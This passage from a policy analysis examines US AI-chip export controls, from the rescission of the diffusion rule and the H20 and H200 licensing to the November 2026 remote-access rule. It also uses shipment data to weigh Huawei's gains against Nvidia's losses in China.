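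TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports more recent shipment figures for China from the market research firm IDC. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and had 34 percent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, and had 28 percent. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, came third with 7 percent. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 while Huawei's rose by at most 272,000, so Huawei replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost, and with weaker chips. By the ratio Anthropic gave BIS, 572,000 Ascend 910Cs would have the computing speed of about 179,000 Nvidia GB200s.

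IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips doesn't fit the revenue from licensed Hopper chips, which was less than $0.9 billion in that half-year. That would be about $1,300 per chip, when an H100 costs over $20,000. IDC must have included other Nvidia products, or chips that reached China by other routes. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn of 2026 that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although the company admitted that good data on Nvidia's share were hard to find. His claim contradicts IDC's count for the first half of the year, but he may be right if IDC overcounted Nvidia's chips.

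Chinese chips are also less important in training than in the market as a whole. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers held more than half of their home market that July, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. DeepSeek had adapted its latest model to Huawei's chips, but Estevez thought this was more about running the model than training it.

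None of this tests the critics' main prediction about the diffusion rule, that buyers in middle-tier countries would turn to China. IDC counted only chips shipped in China, and Huawei's sales at home are weak evidence of how many chips it could export to Brazil or India. Strong demand from Chinese companies might leave it with fewer to export. The shipment count also leaves out how many wafers SMIC makes and how many chips it discards, so it doesn't show which of the two January 2025 figures improved.

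### Whether the controls sped China up

Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year when Nvidia's fell by almost half, as the critics would expect, but most of that change followed the H20 restriction of April 2025. While only Estevez's thresholds were in force, Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers were still growing quickly. The critics' case therefore applies more to the policy of Estevez's successors than to his own.

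China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists two causes of Nvidia's falling share alongside American restrictions: Beijing's promotion of local chips and its requirement that Chinese companies get approval to import Nvidia's. When Washington licensed the H200, Beijing held back purchases that Chinese companies wanted to make. Estevez can reasonably take this as support, because it suggests that Beijing was willing to give up better American chips to help its own industry. Critics can reply that after three years of American restrictions, Beijing had good reason to think any new supply could stop at short notice, and that it might have been more relaxed about imports without the controls.

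Estevez's controls may well have both helped and hurt Huawei. The limits on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, while the limits on chipmaking tools made it harder to supply them. Allen said at CSIS that SMIC's bottleneck was in deposition and etching, two steps that depend on equipment under American control. Market share reflects both effects, and no data show what it would have been without export controls.

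## What the Trump administration did with the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. The regulation took 18 months, and the diffusion rule remained law until then.

### BIS's reasons for dropping the rule

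BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive."

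The industry had made all of these points. But BIS did not repeat the industry's main prediction, that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, or its complaint about consultation. BIS dealt with Chinese competition in separate guidance, issued the same day, on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Foreign data centers that chose Huawei now had to worry about American law, which made Glueck's scenario less likely whether or not American chips were plentiful.

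Other guidance warned of the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the changes together gave companies more checking to do while opening up AI work with countries that the diffusion rule would have limited.

### Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Since 2023, BIS had required licenses for advanced chips going to more than 40 countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It kept those requirements after it dropped the diffusion rule, and they gave Washington something to bargain with. President Trump visited the Gulf the same week. The UAE and the United States announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, and Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI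 company, starting with 18,000 of its GB300 chips.

Six months later, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. By TPP, a GB300 counts as at least two and a half H100s, so each company could buy almost 90,000 H100-equivalents. The diffusion rule's ordinary cap for a whole middle-tier country was 50,000 over three years.

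But sales of this size were also possible under Estevez's diffusion rule, which would have let an approved national company reach 320,000 by 2027. The bigger change was that the Trump administration negotiated terms with individual governments and buyers, whereas Estevez's BIS had published one set of conditions for every middle-tier country. Individual negotiation avoided giving countries as different as India and Luxembourg the same cap, but it did less to address Microsoft's concern that customers need to know years ahead how much computing power they can get.

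### H20 and H200 sales to China

The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and began licensing some sales of it in August. In return, officials expected Nvidia to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. The 2018 export control act barred fees for license applications, and Nvidia told investors that the government had not put the payment into a regulation. Licensed sales came to only about $60 million, so the 15 percent share would have been about $9 million.

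In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. This was a much larger concession than the H20, because the H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The government collected its share with an import tariff on chips passing through the United States.

BIS carried out the decision in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers had to certify that exports to China would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. They also had to list remote users based in China and several other countries.

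The administration also limited a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. After dropping the caps on friendly countries, it had now put one on China. This cap had the same weakness that Glueck had seen in the diffusion rule's percentages. If American companies bought more H200s, Chinese companies could buy more too, even though the chips would be no less dangerous in China.

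BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

Estevez objected to the H200 decision. He did not think Chinese companies could yet make chips as good as the H200. Nvidia gained little from the decision, mainly because Beijing restricted purchases.

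### "Still on the books"

BIS had written the diffusion rule into the export regulations, so a press release could not repeal it. The text would stay in force until BIS published another regulation to remove it. Estevez was therefore right when he said in 2026 that the rule was "still on the books."

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, took the same view in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, agencies must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to strike it down.

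GAO found that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have sent to Congress. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a rule, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. The department replied that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, but GAO distinguished between deciding how to pursue violations and suspending a regulation for everyone. GAO also cited the department's own claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

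GAO could not make the department comply. Its decision mattered to exporters because, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A later administration could in theory pursue a company for sales that BIS had said it would ignore. The company could argue that it had relied on BIS's announcement, which would probably be a good defense. Pillsbury still advised clients to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule.

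BIS's decision not to enforce the diffusion rule also cast doubt on an older control. In November 2023, BIS had begun requiring licenses for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. In January 2025, it merged this requirement for the most powerful chips into the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one still applied.

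On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the part of the license requirements that predated the diffusion rule. BIS therefore applied the same paragraph of the regulations to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia but not to a Malaysian bank. Data center operators could keep using chips they already had. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) blamed the confusion on how BIS had rolled back the diffusion rule.

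This guidance dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips abroad. They could still rent them.

### The rule of November 2026

Remote access was legal because of a longstanding BIS position. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

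Officials were already considering limits in August 2026, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026). BIS filed its rule on November 16, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that policymakers were then scrutinizing Megaspeed, a company involved in deals for $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. These events may have sped up the rule, but work on it had begun months earlier. Huang was back in his post by December 4, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed his return.

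The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It controls the supply of chips to data centers that rent out computing power, but still does not generally treat the renting itself as an export. A seller needs a license if it knows that an overseas data center will use the chips while providing more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

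Data centers that share workloads and data count as one. Suppose an operator in Japan has two such sites with 5,000 H100s each. If it rents 500 at each site to Chinese companies, the rented total is 15.8 million TPP, and anyone sending it additional advanced chips for those sites needs a license. At 350 per site, the total is about 11.1 million and this license requirement does not apply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

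BIS also covered data centers that start serving Chinese companies after their chips arrive. Those already above the limit on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." New chip sales have needed licenses since November 19, apart from a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way, though Johnson applied the 90 days to pending sales. Morrison Foerster considered some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which is understandable given the 2009 advice.

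BIS added a separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Buyers whose ultimate parent company is American are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The rule also tightened the January 2025 controls on advanced wafers, which the Semiconductor Industry Association had criticized. Chip factories and packaging plants now have fewer ways to show that chips are not meant for data centers if exports to the designer's country require a license.

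Finally, BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the exception for developing and producing chips, which the association had wanted to extend to repairs. It also kept the worldwide reach of its control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### Comparison with the diffusion rule

| | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
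| Licenses by country | Worldwide, with exemptions for 18 allies | Countries that needed licenses before the diffusion rule, plus five more |
| National caps | 790 million TPP for each middle-tier country | None |
| American cloud companies | With universal status, up to 7 percent of their computing power in any one non-exempt country | No percentage limit |
| Remote access | Validated end users could not train the most advanced closed models for companies from outside the exempt countries | License for supplying data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
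| Model weights | License for the most advanced closed models | No control |
| Start of restrictions | 120 days after publication | On publication, with 90 days for existing remote access |
| Public comments | Due the day restrictions began | Due 60 days after restrictions began |

The new rule is much narrower for most countries. An Indian company could rent chips in India to train a frontier model without affecting any cap or needing BIS's permission. An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could put 200,000 of them in Malaysia, where the diffusion rule would have allowed 70,000. The company would still have to watch how much it rented to Chinese customers.

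The new rule is stricter for small buyers in the five named countries. Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian bank could have ordered 1,500 H100s without a license. BIS has removed that exemption, so the bank now needs a license, while a similar bank in Poland does not. The new remote access limit also covers more uses, since it applies to running existing models as well as to training.

This approach is fairly close to Glueck's proposal to regulate only very large data centers, but he meant sites big enough to train a frontier model, which takes far more than 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, thought the threshold was low enough to cover almost any AI data center. The approach also addresses the problem that worried Estevez most, without the caps he defended only weakly in 2026.

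The industry had less time to object to the new restrictions before they applied than it had with the diffusion rule in 2025. Critics of the diffusion rule had 120 days before they had to comply, and BIS dropped the rule in that time. The new restrictions began three days after BIS filed the text, with comments open until January 19, 2027. BIS relied on the same exemption from normal rulemaking that it had used under Estevez.

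BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS itself made a mistake with the 2022 chip threshold, so drafting by people outside the bureau is a real concern. Morrison Foerster singled out the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding linked sites together as issues for companies to raise in their comments.

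### Early reactions

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as "an important step." Nanos and colleagues expected further legislation, including a bill on remote access.

Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Chinese internet companies had been building data centers in the region for two years, and Garcia Herrero described Chinese firms as the dominant customers in the region's rental market. She expected the rule to hurt those firms and the data centers' financiers.

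The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. American companies may lose less revenue than that, because some of the contracts may go ahead once BIS issues licenses, and other customers may take the chips. The head of the computing company Liquid Compute says in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) that Asian data centers are already "trying to broker it into the US". Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 have fallen. Restricting foreign use may therefore ease the American chip shortage that Anthropic complained about in 2025.

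The critics' warning about Huawei is harder to assess after only two weeks. Falling rents suggest that Southeast Asia has spare American chips for now, so local companies have little reason to buy Chinese ones. That could change if Nvidia's suspension lasts or BIS is slow to issue licenses. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training more of their models in China and running them in foreign data centers, though the 12 million TPP limit also applies to running models there.

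SemiAnalysis's data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, though Estevez doubted that smuggling mattered much. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. Limits on remote access don't affect chips already in China. The license requirement for the five countries is the part of the new rule that could keep more chips from getting there.
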